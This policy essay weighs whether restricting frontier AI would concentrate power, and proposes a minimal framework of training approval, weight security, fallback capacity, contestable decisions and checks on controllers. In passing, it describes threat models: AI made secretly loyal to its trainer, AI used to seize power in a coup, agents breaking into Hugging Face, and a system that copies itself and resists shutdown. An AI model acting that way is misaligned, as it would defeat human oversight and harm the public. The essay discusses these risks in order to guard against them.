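A restriction on AI research could weaken institutions by concentrating power in a small group of people. Whoever enforces it might become too powerful for institutions to control. A government, for example, could monitor everyone else's large computers while keeping the best models for itself. The law could also give a few companies a permanent lead by stopping anyone from overtaking them. Officials could watch scientists so closely that universities lost their independence.

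### Why does a coup need so many people?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse or warn the public. The hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

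Suppose each person a plot needs has a 2 percent chance of refusing or leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people does so is 0.98^*n*, which is about two in a billion for 1,000 people, 13 percent for 100 and 82 percent for 10. In practice, people's choices are not independent, because people often join whichever side seems to be winning, so large plots succeed more often than these figures suggest. But a plotter who could replace 990 of the 1,000 people with software would still face a much lower risk of refusal or a leak.

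Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to use AI to gain power. A head of state could deploy AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone who trains a model could make it secretly loyal to them, and the model might pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps build. Or a few people could have sole use of a model far better than any other at planning or hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers companies' internal use of AI models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and start using it to gain power.

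An off switch for AI gives no protection against a coup if the plotters control the switch. GideonF (2025) argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that a dictatorship could last indefinitely once it no longer had to fear strikes, protests or a disloyal army.

### What could a small group do with existing models?

A government could use existing models to read its citizens' messages at a tiny fraction of the cost of human readers. Kulveit and colleagues write that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before protesters could exert any pressure. But today's models can't replace most soldiers and police officers, so a plot to seize power would probably still need many people, though perhaps fewer than ten years ago.

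A freeze would also not end the exclusive access that some people already have to powerful models. For example, OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it gives those testers a tool that nobody else has.

A freeze would, however, stop the gap in capability from growing. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability. She thinks the situation would be especially precarious if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because the leading company could gain unprecedented power. A freeze that worked would prevent this, and it would also keep AI from becoming able to replace most of the people needed to carry out a coup. That is a strong reason for anyone who fears a coup to support a freeze. But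 the freeze would have to apply to the government as well, since the government already has an army.

### When does regulation centralise power?

AI tends to centralise power even without regulation. The best models are so expensive to train that only rich organisations can build them. AI may also be easier to control than people are, because its owner can retrain it, test it in millions of situations and restore an earlier copy, and it has no legal right to refuse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a reason to doubt that AI is easier to control, at least for now. Low running costs work against centralisation, because they let millions of people use a skill that one company paid to develop.

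Regulation can make power more or less concentrated. If the leading companies all have to pause while smaller ones carry on, the smaller ones catch up and power becomes less concentrated. If only some of the leaders pause, the others pull further ahead. A rule that permanently limits who may use the best models is probably the most dangerous kind, because it makes a temporary advantage permanent.

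If a law stopped companies from training new models but exempted the army, the army might within a few years have much better models than the courts, the press and the opposition. Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly want a say in when companies release frontier models, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted.

The American government can exercise such control with few formal limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the executive can take a model off the market without a specific statute, published reasons or a route of appeal. It adds that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". A president could therefore punish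 a company for its politics and call it a safety measure. Cato may go too far in saying that the company could not turn to the courts, but a judge can do little to review an order that gives no reasons.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes central control altogether. Thierer points out that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for far-reaching political control. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but some were right, including those for a ban on chemical weapons. Cato's complaint is more useful, because a law with clear criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would answer most of it. Such a law would also leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

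An international agreement might restrain governments better than a national law. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres, so an American president who secretly trained a model to use against domestic opponents would have to hide it from Chinese inspectors. The inspections would not help if the two governments agreed on exemptions that suited both, and other countries would then have little power to object.

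### A lead fixed by law

The draft agreement would forbid newcomers from training models as large as the leading ones already on sale. The companies that were ahead when the agreement began would stay ahead for as long as it lasted.

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose a pause that would affect competition differently. The Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and could review models. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, the pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that officials would adjust each year. Smaller companies could continue below that level, so the leaders would lose some of their advantage, though they might keep more of it than expected. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have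 a Clock* that a follower learns less from the leader as it catches up, so the last part of a gap takes longer to close.

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, stresses that Amodei wants the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke calls the timing of the companies' requests "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese open-weight models are undercutting them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against a "safety cartel". Loke and von Thun also believe the companies'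 safety concerns are genuine.

A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about it, so it is more useful to ask what the rule would cost the company. Expensive paperwork fits the critics' charge well, because a large company can afford it and a small one may not be able to. A freeze fits less well because, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes, the value of these companies depends on investors expecting more breakthroughs. Once a freeze had begun, though, the leading companies would have a strong interest in keeping it in force for everyone else.

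In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) warns more broadly about concentrated control. He thinks breakthroughs come from many people trying different ideas, which central planners and dominant firms tend to discourage. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit but collapsed as the computer revolution took off. American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new firms. In AI, he worries that Nvidia supplied about 92 percent of the specialised chips used for training, and that incumbents lobby for rules that favour them.

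Some of Frey's evidence is out of date. To show that scale was not enough, he cited language models that scored about 5 percent on the ARC reasoning test, but newer models have scored around 98 percent. He is also mainly concerned with productivity, which a society might reasonably sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. But his argument does reveal a weakness in the draft agreement, which would ban many cheap experiments with new methods while the largest existing models stayed on sale. If governments chose this design, they would also need strong competition rules. Von Thun suggests making AI products work with one another so that customers can switch suppliers.

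### Watching the scientists

The draft agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 of these chips unmonitored. Many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so a secret project might eventually need more chips and become easier to find. But inspectors who watched only computers would miss much of the early work, so they would have to watch people as well.

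Scher lists 28 ways to check on research or prevent it. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on scientists' work computers, or require scientists to work in secure rooms without their phones. They could review papers before publication, interview researchers and search homes under international warrants. They could also run sting operations, inviting researchers to join a fake secret project. The list includes polygraph tests, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher doesn't recommend using every method, and he warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

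Such surveillance might cover only perhaps tens of thousands of people at first, although Scher's figure rises to tens of millions if it includes every software engineer. But AI can increasingly do the research itself, and a rogue researcher could ask a chatbot to help. Scher therefore suggests that software could screen both what users type into AI models on monitored chips and what the models answer.

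This would affect ordinary people. Suppose the software screens 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would flag 10,000 innocent conversations every day. If another 10 were about forbidden research and it caught them all, 99.9 percent of the flagged conversations would still be innocent. Companies already screen conversations for misuse, so users might not notice much difference, but sending the flagged conversations to a government would be a large change.

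Research restrictions could also make it harder to hold governments to account. If the law defined restricted research too broadly, an academic might need a government's approval to test the risk model used by its benefits office. Robodebt lasted for years partly because outsiders could not see how officials had reached their decisions, and requiring a licence to study such systems would give officials another way to keep critics out.

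Governments might not need the most intrusive methods, such as lie detectors. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would alone reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, but it seems right that a criminal law and a good system for whistleblowers could achieve a lot.

### Does a ban have to be invasive?

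Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to these worries in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that a ban starting today would intrude on the average person's life no more than nuclear controls do, because cutting-edge AI still needs so many chips. They also want treaties that forbid governments themselves from building superintelligence.

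This is a good reply to the worry that police would search every home for forbidden software, but it is less convincing over the long term because training becomes cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if progress in chips and algorithms continues, but they reply that humanity doesn't have to let that progress continue.

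To see what this requires, take the imaginary dangerous model from earlier, which needs 10^26 operations with today's methods. On the same assumption about chip speed, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 useful operations a year, so training the model in a year takes

10^26 / (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 8,000 chips.

Better algorithms would reduce that number even if chips never improved.

| Gain in training efficiency per year | Chips needed today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
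|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 8,000 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Threefold | 8,000 | 33 | Less than 1 |

Inspectors looking for 8,000 chips can focus on large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors focus on reactors and enrichment plants. If 140 chips are enough, they also have to check universities and medium-sized companies. If a single chip is enough, they have to check almost anyone with a powerful computer, and enforcement starts to resemble the preventive policing that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed. The table ignores memory limits, which would make this harder. It also ignores the pooling of small clusters, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as a problem for inspectors.

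A ban can therefore remain unintrusive for most people only if the restrictions on research work well. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ordinary people could escape close monitoring, but researchers probably could not. The more effectively governments restrict research now, the fewer people they will have to monitor later. Governments also have a reason to start early, because every year of progress before a ban makes it more intrusive.

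Gan reaches a similar result in a model of two rival countries that agree to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and verified safety research by both sides extends it to 25.5 months. The exact figures matter little because they depend on the example's assumptions, but the pattern suggests that monitoring would have to improve throughout a long pause, which would make the governments doing it more powerful.

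Even a ban that ordinary people never noticed could give a few officials too much power. An agency that knew the location and use of every large computer could pass that information to a president who wanted to hurt a newspaper or a rival company. Institutions therefore need safeguards against the agency as well as the laboratories.

### Which safeguards have people tried?

Several parties could share custody of the monitoring data, so that no government could secretly change it or use it alone. Argentina and Brazil have done something similar since 1991 through a joint nuclear agency. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks both countries. This has worked well, but Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, whereas the United States and China are still nuclear rivals.

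The agency that monitors AI should also not develop or operate frontier models. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry. The new regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978, which Scher cites as a precedent for auditors in AI companies.

Court review has a more mixed record. The special court that oversees American intelligence surveillance approved more than 99 percent of the government's requests in its first decades, usually after hearing only the government's side. It also secretly allowed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. After a leak made this public, an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled in 2015 that the law did not permit it. A court overseeing an AI ban should therefore hear from someone who opposes the government's request and publish as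 much of its reasoning as it safely can. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting member countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether a power is still necessary. When the law that the government had used to collect phone records was due to expire in 2015, Congress had to vote on it and ended the bulk collection. It extended the rest of the power several times before letting it lapse in 2020. The Sanders and Casar bill includes appeals and protection for whistleblowers, but Teknófilo reports that its pause has no fixed end date. The pause would end only once the new department was ready, so a government could prolong it by leaving the department understaffed.

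An expiry date on the ban itself would be risky, because a country could prepare in secret and start training the day the ban ended. It would be safer to keep the ban in force but make the monitoring powers expire every two or three years unless the legislature renewed them. Letting those powers lapse would make the ban harder to enforce, so legislators would have a strong reason to replace the powers they disliked with better ones.

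Whistleblowers may be the cheapest safeguard. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI scheme would also have to reward people who reported the government or the monitoring agency, which is harder because a government can prosecute its own staff for revealing secrets. Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, and Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families. Other countries would have to promise that asylum in advance.

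## What is the smallest framework that would prevent total vulnerability?

Total vulnerability is a condition in which no institution could detect, stop or reverse a grave harm done by or with AI. To prevent it, a society needs at least one institution that can act in time against each grave harm, but it doesn't need every institution to work well. If the harm is irreversible, acting in time means preventing it. Keeping the framework small matters because every safeguard takes money and political effort, and governments may never build a framework that demands too much at once.

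### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that the necessary framework might be very large. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments in that world could close physics departments or confiscate glass, but somebody would rediscover the method, and plenty of glass would remain.

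He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved. And motives vary widely, so that many people and states act from self-interest and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

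Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. If it is true, he sees four possible ways to stabilise the world: restrict technology, change people's motives, create extremely effective policing, or create effective global governance.

Bostrom expects little from restricting technology as a whole, because that would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, which he would consider a catastrophe in itself. Slowing particular dangerous technologies makes more sense to him, especially if protective ones arrive sooner. But if defence stays much harder than attack, this only buys time. A freeze on AI research is a targeted restriction, so his argument is a reason not to rely on it alone, but not a reason to reject it.

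Changing motives would help even less against a weapon that individuals could use. Suppose nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then prevents disaster only if the required number falls within one particular factor of two. The chance of that is

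log₁₀ 2 / 6 ≈ 5 percent,

or 10 percent if the range covers only three factors of ten. Bostrom gives the same two figures.

That leaves policing and global governance. In his deliberately unsettling example of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world economic output if it covered everyone.

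### Is surveillance worth the price?

Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction regardless of punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the system caught 99.9 percent of them, the 8 it missed could still destroy a city each. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom suspects that the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. He may be right, but few people would accept it before then.

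Bostrom himself lists several dangers. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and people who knew that everything was recorded might stop saying anything unconventional. If the wrong group captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that things could be done better. Stronger control at home could also make wars between states worse, as tax collection and conscription did in the past. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

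The tags would also create a problem for institutions, because they would hand an enormous amount of judgement to AI, and whoever ran them would be extremely hard to check. Bostrom imagines both people and AI watching the officers, but somebody would have to watch those people too. The system also wouldn't help an office that couldn't work without its software.

His best reply is that international agreements can take decades, while the world may have much less time between noticing a black ball and needing protection from it. But unlike the imaginary glass bomb, frontier AI still needs large data centres, so governments can inspect those instead of everybody's homes. Choosing a smaller framework therefore means betting that governments will act while dangerous AI is still difficult to build.

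### What do rival proposals treat as the minimum?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher's minimum is the option to halt AI development, which they call an "Off Switch". Of the four strategies they compare, they favour creating this option and eventually halting, but they list "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks. They rate the strategy's risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, but its risk of locking in a harmful regime as medium, the same as under today's light regulation.

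In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), Aguirre focuses on a system's properties. He thinks the gravest risks come from AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at once. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a model that only answers questions can't act by itself. Under his proposal, developers could build systems that lacked one of the three properties. The developer of a system with all three would be strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable.

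Aguirre accepts that liability alone isn't enough, so in the chapter *How to not build AGI* he adds licensing and limits on computation. He would cap the computation that goes into a model's output at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the training limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A running system could use up to 10^20 operations a second, or about 250,000 H100s working together at the chip speed assumed earlier. These limits would hardly affect a ministry's software. Security features inside the chips could enforce the limits by requiring a new licence after a certain amount of computation, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding the licence.

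Aguirre says this would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies and no intrusive surveillance. But he concedes that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules and that better algorithms might require lower limits. His plan would therefore weaken over time, as Barnett's would, and its higher starting limit would allow more dangerous models from the beginning.

The next chapter, *Engineering the future*, deals with the AI that would remain. Aguirre expects scams, job losses and manipulation to continue, and thinks decent institutions could probably manage them but might fail. He wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees that include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Even a benefits office would find this demanding. To be 95 percent sure that its software wrongly stops fewer than one payment in 10,000, it would have to check about 30,000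 randomly chosen decisions and find no wrongly stopped payments.

By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the main answer to catastrophic risk and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sorts the resilience measures into four groups: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy capacity that defences require, those that would help however AI developed, and those that would help if AI stayed under human control.

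They object to non-proliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, partly because it relies on one barrier. Their follow-up to the essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recommends spreading defences across society instead. Suppose a single barrier stops 90 percent of attacks, while each of five weaker defences stops half of those that reach it. If the five fail independently, only 0.5^5, or about 3 percent, of attacks get past them all, compared with 10 percent for the single barrier. However, defences that depend on the same AI supplier may fail together, and 3 percent is still too many if the harm from one successful attack would be irreversible.

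Discussing the follow-up on his blog, Downes highlights the objection that resilience requires action by far more people and organisations than non-proliferation does. Hospitals, water companies and benefits offices would all have to act, and many would delay. The follow-up acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking.

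The disagreement with Barnett is partly about speed. Narayanan argues in his slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's transformative effects will take decades and that society is "on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks. The slow spread of AI among American firms fits his forecast well. Astra's ability to attack well-protected systems fits his claim about preparation less well, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for most firms to adopt the model. Following his advice to promote diffusion would also make institutions more dependent on AI unless they kept a way to work without it. But Narayanan and Kapoor needn't oppose rules for benefits offices, since their argument, as a reviewer for Jotwell points out, does not extend to laws against harms from existing AI.

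Rosenbacke and colleagues start with their smallest demand, which is that anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has).

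Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a named owner for every important decision, and a supervisor inside each laboratory with independent funding and stop authority, the power to order a halt rather than just recommend one. Laboratories would also publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose building takes four months and checking takes six, with one team checking one model at a time. The team would finish checking the sixth model 16 months after its developers built it, and by then the developers would have built four more. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this gap as a warning rather than a threshold, because more reviewers would help and a slow review is not necessarily a good one.

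A laboratory can publish its answers without anyone's agreement. It would need a contract to give an outsider the power to stop its work, and a law to make that power last. Publication is a sensible start, but a laboratory could answer all three questions honestly and still train a dangerous model. A supervisor inside a company also can't oversee a model that anyone can download.

Kulveit and colleagues don't propose a minimum framework, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They would begin by measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may own and tax AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies,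 the more reason they have to evade it. They have more hope for strengthening people's own influence, through faster democratic processes, laws that people can understand without AI, and institutions that would keep serving people whose work was no longer needed. These remedies seem worth trying, but several still need basic research before they could become law.

### A test with five failures

The proposals differ partly because they are meant to prevent different failures. One way to find a small framework is to list the main failures and look for the least demanding measure that would prevent each one.

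| Failure | Least demanding measure that closes it |
|---|---|
| A new system that nobody can contain | An outside body must approve the largest training runs and can refuse |
| Escaped weights | Strong security for the weights of dangerous models, and approval before anyone publishes them |
| Dependence without fallback capacity | Staff and procedures that can keep essential work going, tested on real cases |
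| Decisions nobody can contest | Written reasons, and an official who can change the decision before it does serious harm |
| A controller nobody can check | Records open to a separate body with stop authority, whose own orders a court can review |

Fallback capacity means the staff, skills and procedures that let an institution do its work without the AI system. The controller in the last row could be a laboratory, a ministry, the agency that enforces a research limit, or a platform that decides which news citizens see.

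Approval is less demanding than a halt because developers can go ahead when the evidence is good enough, but it would amount to a halt if the evidence never were. Like Barnett's regime, approval would work only if the United States and China both took part, and they would eventually have to restrict research as well. Even the smallest framework would therefore have most of the same difficulties as that regime.

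If the framework lacked only the approval requirement for training, somebody might build a system that copies itself and resists shutdown. Fallback capacity could maintain benefits for a while, but no court could undo the system's release.

If model weights were not protected, thieves could steal a dangerous old model and run it on private computers, even if a regulator refused every new one. Protecting weights would be unnecessary if no dangerous model existed yet, but after Astra it would be rash to assume that none does.

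Without fallback capacity, an office has an off switch but doesn't dare to use it. This weakens the other measures too. If stopping a faulty system would leave a million people without money, a supervisor will hesitate to order it, and a court may hesitate to uphold the order.

It might seem that a good auditor could replace the right to contest a decision. But auditors look at samples. If an error affects one case in 10,000 and the auditor reads 1,000 files, the chance of finding even one example is

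1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10 percent.

Each person harmed by the error knows of at least one example, so individual complaints reveal rare mistakes that audits miss. Complaints can't replace audits either. People can't contest a risk report they have never heard of, as with SyRI, and claimants alone couldn't have discovered the legal advice that officials hid during Robodebt. Without an independent check, a controller could also use the other safeguards for its own purposes, for example by refusing approval only to its critics.

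This kind of test calls for caution. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that adopting only part of a set of reforms can be worse than adopting none, because powerful actors adapt to the existing rules and exploit the gap left by the missing ones. For instance, publishing a model's weights does little to spread power if a few companies own the computers. Similarly, an agency that can forbid AI training may be more dangerous than no agency if nobody can check it. A government should therefore set up an independent check on the agency before or when it grants that power.

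The five measures are put together from these proposals and from cases such as Robodebt, and a smaller set might also work. Somebody else might merge two of the failures or add a sixth, such as war between states that both use AI. "Least demanding" is also a judgement, since a measure that costs little money may greatly restrict freedom. The test still shows that each measure guards against something the others don't.

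### One agency, one outside model

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model that runs on its supplier's computers to decide 10,000 claims a week. The agency can lose access to the model without warning, as users of Fable 5 did during the 18-day restriction in June 2026.

A caseworker without the software can decide 40 claims a week, so replacing it completely would take 250 people. But if one claim in ten is urgent, the agency needs only 25 caseworkers to handle the urgent ones by hand, so that nobody in urgent need goes without money. People who already receive benefits can keep receiving the same payment until somebody reviews it. During an 18-day interruption, about 23,000 less urgent claims would pile up. If the software could then handle 12,000 claims a week, the agency would clear the backlog in roughly 12 weeks.

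The 25 caseworkers should decide real claims every week, because they won't be good at it if they practise only during emergencies. The agency could also compare their decisions with the model's. Lovén suggests offering people a human-only service and counting how many choose it, as a sign of whether they still trust the automated one. The agency could do this cheaply with the same staff. A second supplier or a private copy of an open-weight model would also help during an interruption, but it might make the same mistakes as the first model and couldn't fully replace the caseworkers.

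To make its decisions contestable, the agency would have to tell each claimant which facts and rule led to a refusal. A caseworker could then override the software, and existing payments would continue in the meantime. If the model can't produce reasons that match how it reached its answer, it can still sort the files, but a caseworker should make the decision.

The agency shouldn't judge its own record. An ombudsman could receive the logs directly from the supplier, so that officials couldn't remove the embarrassing parts. The ombudsman could also suspend the software after a serious error. The register of AI agents that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would also help. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose requires, and an expiry date. An agent set up to chase missing documents during a busy month would then stop automatically unless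 somebody renewed it.

The agency can do almost nothing about the first two failures. If somebody stole the model's weights, fraudsters might test fake claims on a private copy until it approved some. The agency could have its caseworkers handle claims for a while, but it couldn't get the weights back. It also couldn't stop a distant laboratory from training a more dangerous model.

### How much of this is already law?

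The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. A public agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before using it, the agency must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe what it will do if something goes wrong.

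These duties cover much of what an office needs, but they don't clearly require it to be able to keep working after it presses the stop button. An agency could train its overseers properly, give them full authority and still have nobody who could process a claim by hand. A court might one day decide that effective oversight includes a duty to keep fallback capacity, but writing that duty into the law would be safer. Banks in the EU already have similar duties. They must have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and must test whether they could carry on after a disruption.

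The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices, according to the National Law Review. An office that loses 10 percent of its experienced investigators a year would lose about 13 out of 100 during the 16-month delay to December 2027. The Act as first passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. For many agencies, the most important duties may take effect after the staff who could have served as a fallback have left.

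Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a more basic criticism, that the Act borrows from product safety law and concentrates on the moment a product enters the market. The criticism is only partly fair, since providers must also monitor their systems after sale. But the weakness is real, because an office comes to depend on a product gradually, and a product that was safe to buy may be unsafe to rely on ten years later.

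American audit laws are narrower. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. Connecticut has required its state agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for discrimination. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have required users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects every year and offer people an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed it before it took effect. These audits can reveal that a system treats one group worse than another, but they don't test whether an agency could manage without the system, and the auditor has no power to switch it off.

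| Measure | Already in law | Voluntary | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for the largest training runs | Nothing in the EU or US | Companies' own safety rules and pauses | A body that can refuse |
| Protection of weights | EU security duty for the most capable models | Companies' decisions to keep weights private | Approval before publication |
| Fallback capacity | Continuity rules for EU banks | Agencies' own plans | A general duty for public bodies |
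| Contestable decisions | EU data protection law; hearings for US welfare claimants | Better explanations than the law requires | Reasons that reflect how a model reached its answer |
| A check on the controller | Courts, ombudsmen, and the European Commission's powers over models on the market | Embedded evaluators | Outside stop authority over research |

The right to contest a decision is the safeguard best established in law. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and in 2023 the EU's highest court applied this to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. An office therefore can't always escape the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that officials must normally offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal show how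 long officials can ignore a right of appeal, so the main task is to enforce it.

Training approval is the furthest from being in place, because it needs new laws in several countries and an agreement between rivals. Fallback capacity is also missing almost everywhere, but building it requires no treaty or new technology. For example, the head of a benefits agency could ask 25 caseworkers to start deciding urgent claims by hand next Monday.
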